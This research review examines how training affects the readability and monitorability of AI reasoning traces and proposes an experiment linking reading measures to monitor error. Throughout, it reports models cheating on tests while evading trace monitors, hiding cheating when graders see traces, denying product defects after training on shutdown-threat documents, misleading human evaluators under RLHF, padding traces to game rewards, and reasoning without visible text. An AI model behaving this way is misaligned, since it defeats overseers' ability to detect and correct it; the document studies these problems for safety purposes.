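The traces lost two thirds of their length, while the grade on the science questions fell by about 8%, so most of the deleted text was unnecessary under the rubric. But the model also solved fewer problems, so it did need some of that text. Its mathematics performance dropped even though the penalty applied only to science questions that it answered correctly every time. Brevity learned on easy questions seems to have carried over to hard ones.

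A combined grade can't show whether the traces became less complete or less readable. A trace graded 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage gets 3.46, as does one with those grades reversed. Anwar and colleagues describe the damage as a loss of coverage, and one of their examples fits this. The compressed model was asked how a hydrogen atom drops from one state to another in two steps. It wrote that a quantity called m can change by 0 or by 1 in either direction, but then continued as if m could only stay at 0, which left out two of the three routes. The trace is clipped, but a physicist could read it without trouble.

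To find out whether brevity itself was the problem, the researchers trained the model with shortened traces further in two ways. One rewarded it for every extra token in its trace. The other rewarded traces that made the model's own output easier to predict than its other traces for the same question did. Both worked about equally well. The second method recovered 56% of the lost grade on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. That brought the grade to about 3.66, close to the model's 3.62 when the penalty had shortened its traces by a similar amount. In this setting, the grade seems to follow length fairly closely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also found that longer traces are easier to monitor.

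Length did not help when a model had learned to conceal something. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write programs that passed the visible tests while a monitor read its traces and looked for cheating. It learned to cheat in 86% of cases, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheats. The researchers then tried the same two remedies and compared versions whose traces had almost the same average length:

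| | Average trace (tokens) | Cheats caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 53 | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| Then rewarded for longer traces | 233 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Then rewarded for informative traces | 237 | 37.4% | 3.9% | 1.4 |

(The values of d′ are calculated from the average rates.) The monitor was almost no better at detecting cheating when the traces had more than four times as many words. A person would have needed four times as long to read them, with no better chance of finding the cheat.

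Reading time is a misleading measure of how a length penalty affects readability, because the compressed traces are almost certainly quicker to read but contain less of what a monitor needs. At 0.75 words per token and 240 milliseconds per word, the median science trace would have taken about two minutes to read before the penalty and 41 seconds afterwards. Denser wording could not plausibly cancel out that saving, since at 3 milliseconds per bit, each remaining word would need some 157 extra bits of surprisal.

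The penalty may also affect how well a model can follow instructions about its trace. Anwar and colleagues gave the models instructions that restricted what their traces could contain. The original model complied 3.2% of the time, and the compressed one 9.1%. A short trace has fewer chances to break a rule, but after a correction for length the compressed model still complied about 6% of the time, nearly twice as often as the original.

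Training small open models on mathematics with a length penalty can make their traces more likely to disclose that an answer came from a hint in the question. The same training can also encourage shortcuts, such as checking a text for spelling mistakes paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word.

### Is odd wording the default?

Phrases like "parted disclaim marinade" come mainly from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, and its close relatives. Sullivan and Koller quote an extract from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in which the words "Ear illusions" are followed by a line about final code steps. Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning normally produces such wording or whether it is peculiar to how OpenAI trained one family of models.

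Some researchers think reinforcement learning makes traces harder to read by default, because nothing in the reward ties words to their usual meanings. People's private notes become unreadable to others for much the same reason. These researchers also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read. They think the more serious change is gradual, with words taking on new meanings as a model learns to solve problems. They consider the strings of repeated words in o3's traces a distraction, because many of them seem to have appeared only during later safety training.

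Others think it is an artefact. They point out that many developers' models, including some more capable than o3, write traces much closer to ordinary English. The gibberish Jose reported in R1 seems to have come from a faulty host, which removes one of the main examples from outside OpenAI.

They also argue that terse traces imitate human shorthand instead of using an efficient new code. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training included a length penalty, abbreviates names in puzzles about animals, such as "Fish" to "Fs" and "Dog" to "Dg". Each of these abbreviations takes two tokens while the full word takes one, so the model probably didn't learn them as a way to save tokens. The Chinese in such traces sometimes contains errors typical of people who type Chinese phonetically, so the style may come from hurried human notes in the training data.

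If the shorthand comes from people, surprisal under an ordinary reference model should measure its readability reasonably well, because that model was probably trained on similar notes. Surprisal should work much less well for words that acquired new meanings during the reasoning model's training. The two views therefore also differ on how useful reading measures will be.

The experiment with three small models gives some support to both. Reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow in two of the models, even though the training pipeline was ordinary. But it did not do this in the third, and even the two affected models' traces were nothing like o3's. Sullivan and Koller also discuss earlier research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. A model that starts with readable reasoning may therefore keep it, while one that starts with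 odd reasoning may pass it on to any successor trained on its traces.

### When graders see the trace

Readable traces from other developers support the artefact view only if nobody trained those traces to be readable. Outsiders usually can't tell, and developers have accidentally let graders see traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI disclosed that this happened with several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, although its policy is to avoid it. Similar errors affected several of Anthropic's Claude models, which people often cite as examples of readable reasoning.

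A grader that prefers clear and helpful prose will reward traces written that way, even if no one has told it to judge them. These models' readable traces are therefore weak evidence about what happens when training doesn't grade traces. But OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability in the affected models, although it allowed for effects that are harder to measure. If there was too little grading to make the traces less revealing, there may also have been too little to explain why they are readable.

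An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, broadly accepted OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

Grading traces more heavily can make a model less likely to mention its cheating in them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google DeepMind describes a small training run whose rewards depended on the traces. During the run, the share of the model's cheating attempts that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the traces, the model kept mentioning its cheating about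 as often as before.

No measure of reading difficulty would detect this damage. If a trace no longer contains "I will make the program return 2,315.25 for every loan", the remaining sentences may be perfectly clear, and a grader that rewards clear prose could even have made them easier to read. Surprisal might therefore fall even as the share of hidden cheating triples.

Hiding traces from the grader reduces the pressure on them but does not remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that grading only the output can still affect the trace. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise this to its traces. Also, each word depends on the words before it, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

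A model can even learn concealment from reading about it. Anwar and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B trained on invented documents that contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Some taught it to hide product defects from customers, and others described the threat of a shutdown and a monitor that would read its traces. After this training, the model denied the defect in 56% of cases where one existed, and a monitor reading its traces recognised only 40% of the denials as deceptive. Rewarding longer traces increased their average length from 124 to 374 tokens but left the monitor's success rate at 39%. Rewarding informative traces raised the success rate to 93% without making the traces longer.

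It is still disputed whether outcome-based training, which rewards only answers, makes the wording of traces drift by default, because few developers publish what they did to their traces. The best test would be to train the same base model this way several times, varying only the traces it had seen beforehand, and check whether the wording drifts every time. The evidence so far shows that outcome-based training can produce odd wording, but not how often.

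### Reasoning that never reaches the page

All the pressures so far act on text that the model still writes. OpenAI's November 2026 study examined a more basic problem, which is that models are becoming able to do more without writing. It used two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Reasoning without a trace improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity.

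Perplexity is another way to express average surprisal. If a model finds a large sample of text to have an average surprisal of $\bar{s}$ bits per token, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\bar{s}}$$

A model that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens each time. At 2.9 bits, its perplexity is about 7.5. The main goal of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is to lower perplexity.

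Better prediction also seems to make a model's own traces less necessary. The evidence collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) shows a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what their finished versions can do without a trace. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation alone can't show which of these differences matters.

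Changes in architecture could more directly weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of reasoning must pass through the trace. A looped Transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can carry out more steps in a row without writing them down. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, according to draganover.

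When OpenAI released Astra, outside safety researchers already thought it reasoned less in visible text, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Constantin also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested leading models before their release and found that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

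Reading measures don't detect this loss, and can even count it as an improvement. Suppose the agent with the loan program works out its fake repair internally and writes only, "The program now returns the correct value." That sentence takes about two seconds to read, has low surprisal and would get full marks for legibility. An empty trace takes no time to read, so a developer who tracked only reading time would see steady improvement as the reasoning disappeared. OpenAI calls its own two signs imperfect, but they at least respond when reasoning is missing from the trace.

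### Predicted effects on reading

Nobody appears to have measured surprisal or human reading time before and after any of these kinds of training. The entries in the table below are therefore inferred, except for some of the changes in length. They assume a reference model trained on ordinary prose and readers who read the whole trace once.

These predictions rest on results from ordinary reading, where total reading time depends mostly on the number of words. A length penalty should raise the average surprisal of the remaining words, since predictable grammatical words are among the first to be cut. Outcome-based training could raise surprisal through odd wording or lower it through repetition.

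| Training pressure | Length of trace | Surprisal per word (inferred) | Time per word (inferred) | Time for whole trace (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answers alone, on tasks new to the model | Longer in R1-Zero | Higher where wording drifts, lower where the trace repeats itself | Slightly higher or unchanged | Longer, mostly because of the extra words |
| Length penalty | Shorter | Higher | Higher | Shorter |
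| Grader that sees the trace and prefers clear prose | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Depends on length |
| Training on an earlier model's traces | Similar to the earlier model's | Similar to the earlier model's | Similar to the earlier model's | Similar to the earlier model's |
| Lower perplexity, or more computation before each word | Shorter, sometimes empty | Little change in what remains | Little change in what remains | Shorter, or zero |

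## What happens when readability is itself rewarded in training?

Developers who want readable traces could add a readability score to the reward. Under Goodhart's law, however, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once it becomes a target. In human writing, surprisal tracks reading difficulty partly because familiar words and expected constructions lower both. But training makes any higher-scoring text more probable, including text that is unlike human writing and that no reading experiment has covered.

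### Average surprisal as a reward

A simple version would subtract a tenth of a point for each bit of average surprisal:

$$r = c - 0.1\,\bar{s}$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{s}$ is the trace's average surprisal per word under a fixed reference model. A right answer after a trace that averages 5 bits gets a reward of 0.5. If the model then repeats the whole trace, and the repeated words have only 0.1 bits each, the average falls to 2.55 bits and the reward rises to about 0.75. A wrong answer gets a reward below zero, so the model still has to keep the reasoning it needs, but it can increase its reward by padding the trace.

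Padding lowers average surprisal far more easily than clear writing does. The language teachers who simplified newspaper articles for the readability evaluation lowered it by only 0.24 bits per word. A model could get the same reduction in a 1,000-word trace that averages 5 bits per word by adding 51 words at 0.1 bits each. It could repeat a conclusion, or put a stock phrase such as "Let me check this step carefully" before each calculation, since a reference model soon assigns a repeated phrase a high probability. The padding would add about 12 seconds to a monitor's reading time without making any sentence clearer.

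Penalising total surprisal would remove the gain from padding, but every word the model left out would then increase its reward. The sentences whose removal would increase the reward most are often unexpected ones that a monitor needs, such as "I deleted the audit log". A model could increase its reward by writing "I ran the tests again" instead, or by leaving the sentence out.

### Rewarding a single language

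DeepSeek-AI used a much simpler readability reward to stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, it added this proportion to the rest of the reward:

$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones gets a language reward of 0.9. In a separate test, the reward left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower coding results because people prefer the more readable traces. R1 had also trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning beforehand, so the language reward can't fully explain its readability.

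Mistral gave its reasoning model a reward bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, the trace and the answer were in the same language. According to *Magistral* (2025), earlier versions without such a constraint often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The bonus nearly eliminated this mixing while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks.

These rewards work because a model can hardly score well without writing mostly in the right language, which is all the developers wanted. But "parted disclaim marinade" would get full marks, because every word is English. Padding can also raise the score slightly in DeepSeek's version. A model with 100 Chinese words in a 1,000-word trace can go from 0.9 to 0.95 by adding 1,000 English words.

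DeepSeek-AI was more cautious about graders that judge quality. It used no trained reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them. To interfere less with the reasoning, its helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, but its safety grader scored the trace as well.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward text that is easy to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors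 as on less optimised solutions.

The researchers then set up a game between this large model, called the prover, and a much smaller verifier that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is told at random to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that do. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the prover's reward is

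$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In each new round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles, so a trick that had fooled one verifier was less likely to fool the next.

In the main human test, 75 participants made nearly 16,000 judgments. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until they did as well as they did on solutions from the model before training. The helpful prover solved many more problems than that starting model, but fewer than the model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think they may have overstated it, because the model had to find the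 answer and explain it in the same text.

This is the best evidence that training can make a model's reasoning easier for people to check, but it covers only school mathematics problems with known answers. Two variations show how much the result depends on the grader. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover produced the kind of stock phrases that a surprisal reward would encourage. When asked for the age of a girl's father, it proposed to "define some useful concepts to help better understand" other concepts, then answered "385". The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have prevented this.

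In the other variation, the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was correct. In early rounds, the prover learned to write convincing solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time. Later verifiers were harder to fool, but in a flawed pilot study with ten participants, people showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. A surprisal score would probably be easier to exploit than these verifiers, because nobody retrains its reference model in response to exploits.

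Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the original reasoning alone and training a second model to rewrite it for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) takes this approach, with a "translator" that turns a fixed model's solution into a form that is easier to check. The first model can then be trained purely for accuracy. But a monitor who reads only the translation will miss the deleted log file if the translator leaves it out.

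### Training for human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes outputs better or just more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

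The story model trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
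|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. Evaluators did not try less hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after, and their time on each program rose from 540 to 558 seconds. Such a small change would have given little warning of the increase in errors.

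Training made the story model's arguments easier to follow because they became more consistent. Before training, the model had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. Evaluators missed more errors on both tasks. They were judging finished answers rather than reasoning traces, but the story results fit the earlier concern that smooth text can hide mistakes.

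Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input left out the stories entirely, so they could reward a plausible argument but had no means of checking whether it was true.

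Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model, and this time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models on the other two tasks. The original researchers replied that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design.

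The size of the 2024 effect is therefore poor evidence about well-run training for human approval. But the effect is still relevant to readability rewards, because a readability score also doesn't measure whether a trace is true. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

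### Rewarding traces for being informative

The reward for informative traces mentioned in the previous section, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposed in October 2026, needs neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad. For each question x, the model produces n traces z, each followed by an output o. The reward for attempt i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log_2 p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

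where |o| is the length of the output in tokens, and the model itself supplies the probabilities. Take a one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the trace earns log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. It would earn nothing if the answer were equally probable after all four traces. The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will do.

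Anwar and colleagues added a reward cap and a penalty. They set the cap within each group so that the most informative quarter of traces earned nothing extra, which directs training towards the least informative ones. The penalty applied if the model's outputs after a given trace moved too far from what the original model would have produced after the same trace. Without it, a model could use a private code that predicts its outputs perfectly, such as writing "blue" before every cheat and "green" before every honest solution.

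Besides helping monitors, the method changed how the three damaged models from the previous section behaved:

| Model | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a length penalty | Correct science answers | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| | Correct mathematics answers | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained to evade a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
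| Trained on documents about concealment | Product defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Product defects disclosed | 17.3% | 74.6% |

A trace can become more informative because it discloses what the model would have done anyway, or because the model changes its behavior and the trace openly describes the new behavior. The programming model mostly changed its behavior. When the researchers swapped traces between the old and new versions, the new traces led even the old version to write correct code.

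Informativeness can also go wrong as a target without the constraint. When it was removed, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheats instead of 37.4%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3.9% to 20.1%. On science questions, traces grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens, and only 27.4% of answers were right.

### Informative to whom?

A trace can be highly informative and still unreadable to people. If a model can process a cipher as well as English, encoding all its traces in that cipher leaves the mutual information unchanged. The constraint discourages new codes, but it preserves the meanings words already had in the original model. For example, if "window" already meant an unchecked step, it could keep that meaning after training.

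Anwar and colleagues recognise this and treat illegible information as a separate problem that needs more work. Three language models graded the traces that had recovered from the length penalty, and each gave a combined grade for coverage and legibility that was 0.18 to 0.19 points higher out of 4. No humans graded the traces, and the gain could come from coverage alone. In the hydrogen example from the previous section, the new trace includes the two routes that were missing from the shortened one, but it adds a false start and several unanswered questions. A physicist would learn more from the new trace but would probably take longer to read it.

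Rewarding readability could increase or decrease reading time. On a set of ethical questions, the average trace grew from 33 to 61 sentences, while the share of passages that measurably affected the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, traces became 11% shorter, yet a model monitor became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

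The reward can also encourage a model to reveal things unrelated to what the monitor wants to know, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. A trace that lists a program's variable names makes the program easier to predict without revealing that it cheats. If the agent with the loan program writes the same fake repair whatever its trace contains, the formula also gives it no reward for admitting the fake, because the output is equally probable after every trace.

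### A training target or a test?

One reason to keep readability measures out of training is that training against a trace grader can produce traces that score well while hiding what matters. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* discusses earlier work that showed this. Another reason is that developers would lose a warning sign. A sudden rise in surprisal can alert them to strange wording if they have never trained on it. Once they have, a low score may show only that the model has learned to get low scores.

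Leaving traces out of the reward doesn't keep them readable either. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't limit how far their language can drift, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of lost monitorability. The language rewards show that a light constraint can fix one kind of unreadable text with little downside.

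A developer who wanted to constrain surprisal could set a limit instead of rewarding ever lower scores. One possible penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\; \max_j \bar{s}_j - L\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the average surprisal of the j-th block of 50 words and L is the limit. With a limit of 12 bits, ordinary prose at about 5 bits would incur no penalty, so the model would gain nothing by padding it. Repetition elsewhere in the trace would not hide a long garbled passage, because each block counts separately. A single unexpected sentence, such as the one about the audit log, would rarely push its block over the limit.

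This design is untested, and a model could still dilute a short garbled phrase with padding in the same block. A limit would also not prevent euphemisms, private meanings or missing steps. The case for constraining which language a model reasons in is much stronger, because two developers have done it with little or no downside and the score is hard to raise without writing in the right language. Surprisal is easy to cheat and its benefit to monitors is unknown, so developers have better reason to use it only for evaluation.

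## How could one test whether reading measures predict monitor error?

A direct test would have people check the same reasoning in several wordings and measure whether they miss more problems in the wordings that are slower to read or have higher surprisal. The test has to measure detection because, as Davies and Bearman point out, a model can do well on every indicator of trace quality and still evade its monitors. The design proposed here uses 48 excerpts and 96 monitors, though a pilot might change these numbers.

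### One excerpt, eight texts

Researchers would start with excerpts of about 300 words from real traces, written by several models working on software tasks. Editors would then prepare four versions of each excerpt. Part of one might look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Only the owner may approve changes to the payment code. The tests pass on both servers. The reviewer has approved the change, so I can merge it. |
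| Compressed | payment code: owner approves, nobody else. tests ok, both servers. The reviewer has approved the change, so I can merge it. |
| Drifted vocabulary | Payment code is owner-gated. Both servers are green-locked. The reviewer has approved the change, so I can merge it. |
| Padded | Only the owner may approve changes to the payment code. The tests pass on both servers. They pass on the first server, and they also pass on the second. The reviewer has approved the change, so I can merge it. |

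In the full excerpt, several paragraphs separate the rule about approval from the last sentence, which breaks that rule. Changing "reviewer" to "owner" in the last sentence removes the error. Each excerpt has four versions, each with and without the error, for 384 texts in all. The faulty sentence has the same wording in all four versions, so any difference in detection must come from the text around it.

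All versions of an excerpt have to contain the same information. The padded version repeats the sentence about the tests rather than the rule, because repeating the rule would remind readers of it. The drifted version has to explain "owner-gated" once, or it would contain less information than the plain one. Two experts who don't know the purpose of the study should list every claim in each version, and the researchers should drop an excerpt if the lists differ. The experts should also have unlimited time to look for the problem. If they find it in the plain version but not in the compressed one, the editors have probably removed something that readers need.

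Half of the drifted versions should use unfamiliar terms such as "owner-gated". The rest should give familiar words new senses, as in the earlier invented example where "window" meant a step that nobody checks. Surprisal will probably rise much more for the unfamiliar terms than for the familiar words, so the study could show whether monitors miss problems in text whose low surprisal suggests it is easy to read.

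Planted problems may not resemble the ones that models produce. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, but it was not known whether real papers contain a similar mix of errors. Half of the 48 problems should therefore come from real traces, which experts would correct to make the sound versions. Half of the 48 should also conflict with a distant statement, as in the payment example, while the rest should be visible within a single step. Hard wording will probably matter more for the distant conflicts, because readers have to remember one statement until they reach the other.

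All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were omissions. This study should still leave omissions out, because a missing step has no reading time to measure and no sentence for a monitor to mark. Its results would therefore not apply to omissions.

### The monitors and their task

Each monitor judges all 48 excerpts but sees each one in only one of its eight forms. Eight reading lists distribute the forms so that every monitor gets six excerpts in each. This arrangement, called a Latin square, prevents monitors from recognising a problem from another version and allows the wordings to be compared within the same people. Bhambri and colleagues showed each kind of trace to separate participants, so a difference between groups of readers could have been mistaken for a difference between traces.

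The monitors should be programmers who have practised on plain traces until they catch about eight in ten problems with few false alarms. Researchers should record each monitor's experience and test their vocabulary and programming knowledge, because a text that is hard for one monitor may be easy for another.

For each text, the monitor flags it or passes it, marks the faulty sentence, and states how likely it is that something is wrong. Marking the sentence separates people who found the problem from people who flagged the text on a hunch. The stated probabilities help distinguish skill from caution. Some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* checked claims in a browser. Monitors here can't use outside tools, because searching would add time that has nothing to do with how hard the text is to read.

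Half of the monitors have no time limit, and the other half get 75 seconds per text, regardless of length. Reading a 300-word plain version once in that time requires a speed of 240 words a minute, and a 600-word padded version requires 480. Medical students in *Reading and skimming clinical information* averaged 202 words a minute when reading for comprehension and 471 when skimming, so monitors with a time limit would have to skim the padded texts.

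### Whose reading times?

Finding a problem can make a monitor read for longer, so a monitor's reading time should not be used to predict whether that same monitor finds the problem. For example, someone who notices that the reviewer was not allowed to approve the change will probably stop and go back to the rule. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008) tracked readers' eye movements on passages containing hard-to-spot errors of meaning, and found disruption only when readers also reported the error. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis on the same question, found some weak signs of disruption when readers missed the error.

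The Latin square can avoid this. The 48 monitors without a time limit read in front of an eye tracker, so six of them read each text. One can then use their reading times on the sound version of a wording to predict how often other monitors miss the problem in the flawed version. No monitor contributes to both figures, and the reading times don't include any reaction to the problem because the sound version doesn't contain it.

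These times have to come from people who are monitoring. In *One page of text*, people who checked spelling read more slowly and skipped fewer words than people reading normally, and they understood less. Times from ordinary reading might rank the four wordings differently.

Six readers is a small sample, so the researchers should check how well the average times from three of them agree with those from the other three. If the times are mostly noise, they will fail to predict misses even if difficulty does affect misses. Self-paced reading can add more people cheaply. For example, if 167 people each read 24 sound extracts of about 100 words, each of the 192 sound texts would have around 21 readers. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026), an online study using the Maze task, kept 167 of the 191 people it recruited, which suggests how many to invite.

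The Maze task would help find which words cause the delay, but only in the plain, drifted and padded versions. Compressed text has so little grammar that the wrong word might fit as well as the right one.

Rules for excluding readers also need care. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) excluded self-paced readers who answered fewer than five of six comprehension questions correctly. That is reasonable for studying attentive reading, but here it could remove people because they found a text too hard, which is the effect researchers want to measure. They should judge attention from a few easy extra texts instead.

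Finally, a smaller group should monitor 12 complete traces of about 3,000 words each, in plain and compressed versions. Twelve traces are too few to estimate hit rates reliably, but total reading times would show whether differences between excerpts also appear in complete traces.

### Choosing the reference models in advance

For each text, the researchers calculate average surprisal per word, leaving out the faulty sentence. They should use several reference models, because a result that holds for only one may be due to chance. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared 30 models on eye-tracking data, and surprisal from one of the smallest, Pythia-70m, predicted reading times best. Pythia-70m, GPT-2 and one large recent model would cover a wide range of models.

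Researchers have to choose which version of surprisal to use, including which layer of the model it comes from, before they look at the monitors' errors. Otherwise they could pick whichever version happened to fit those errors. The choice of layer matters because, in earlier research that Hayakawa and Saggion review, surprisal from the final layer did not always predict reading times best.

### Comparing the predictors

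The main analysis is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that monitor i finds the problem in text j:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_j + \beta_2 L_j + \beta_3 X_i + \beta_4 N_{ij} + u_i + v_{b(j)}$$

D is a measure of the text's difficulty, such as reading time per word, in standard deviations from the average. L is the text's length, X is the monitor's expertise, and N is how many texts the monitor has already judged. The term u accounts for differences in skill between monitors, and v accounts for differences in how easy the problems in each excerpt are to find, whatever its wording. The effect of difficulty should also vary between monitors and between excerpts. If β₁ were −0.77, an increase in difficulty of one standard deviation would reduce an 80% chance of detection to 65%.

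One could also run the same regression on the sound texts, with false alarms as the outcome. This would show whether difficult wording makes people worse at telling sound texts from faulty ones or just less willing to flag anything.

A developer could use a reading measure to choose between two wordings of one trace, or to pick out the traces monitors are most likely to misjudge. These uses need separate tests. To test the first use, the researchers compare each version with the average of the four versions of the same excerpt. To test the second, they have to predict errors on excerpts the regression has not seen. They can fit it to 44 excerpts, predict errors on the other four, and repeat until they have predictions for all 48.

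All eight forms of an excerpt have to stay together when the data is split for training and testing, or the regression could learn how hard a problem is from another version. Shubi and colleagues' text-only model predicted whether people would answer a question correctly with a balanced accuracy of 63.1% when its training data included other people's answers about the same paragraph. For new articles, its balanced accuracy was only 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

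The reading measures then have to improve on cheaper predictors:

- the number of words
- the amount of repetition and backtracking, which Roytburg and colleagues counted
- an autorater's legibility score from 0 to 4
- ratings of how easy the text was, from monitors who read the sound version

The researchers should add surprisal to these predictors, then reading times, and record how much each improves the predictions of monitor error. If surprisal works as well as reading times, a developer could compute it instead of timing people. If reading times help but surprisal doesn't, the developer would have to keep timing people.

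Earlier results suggest that any improvement may be small. Shubi and colleagues' best model with eye movements reached 59.2% across all their tests of ordinary reading, compared with 58.7% for text alone. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) predicted answers from eye movements, word frequency and word length. Given two people, only one of whom had answered correctly, its model would pick the right one 52.9% of the time for new texts and 55.4% for new readers. Adding surprisal changed these figures by less than one percentage point. However, both studies tried to predict a particular person's answer from that person's eye movements. Averages over several readers may be better at showing which texts are hard.

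### How many judgements?

Suppose monitors find 80% of the problems in plain text, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 65%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent judgements of flawed texts for each wording is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.80 - 0.65)^2} \approx 136$$

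But judgements of the same text are not independent, because some problems are obvious to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. If m people judge each text and their results have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With six monitors per text and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the study needs about 270 judgements per wording. The 48 monitors without a time limit provide 288 (48 × 6).

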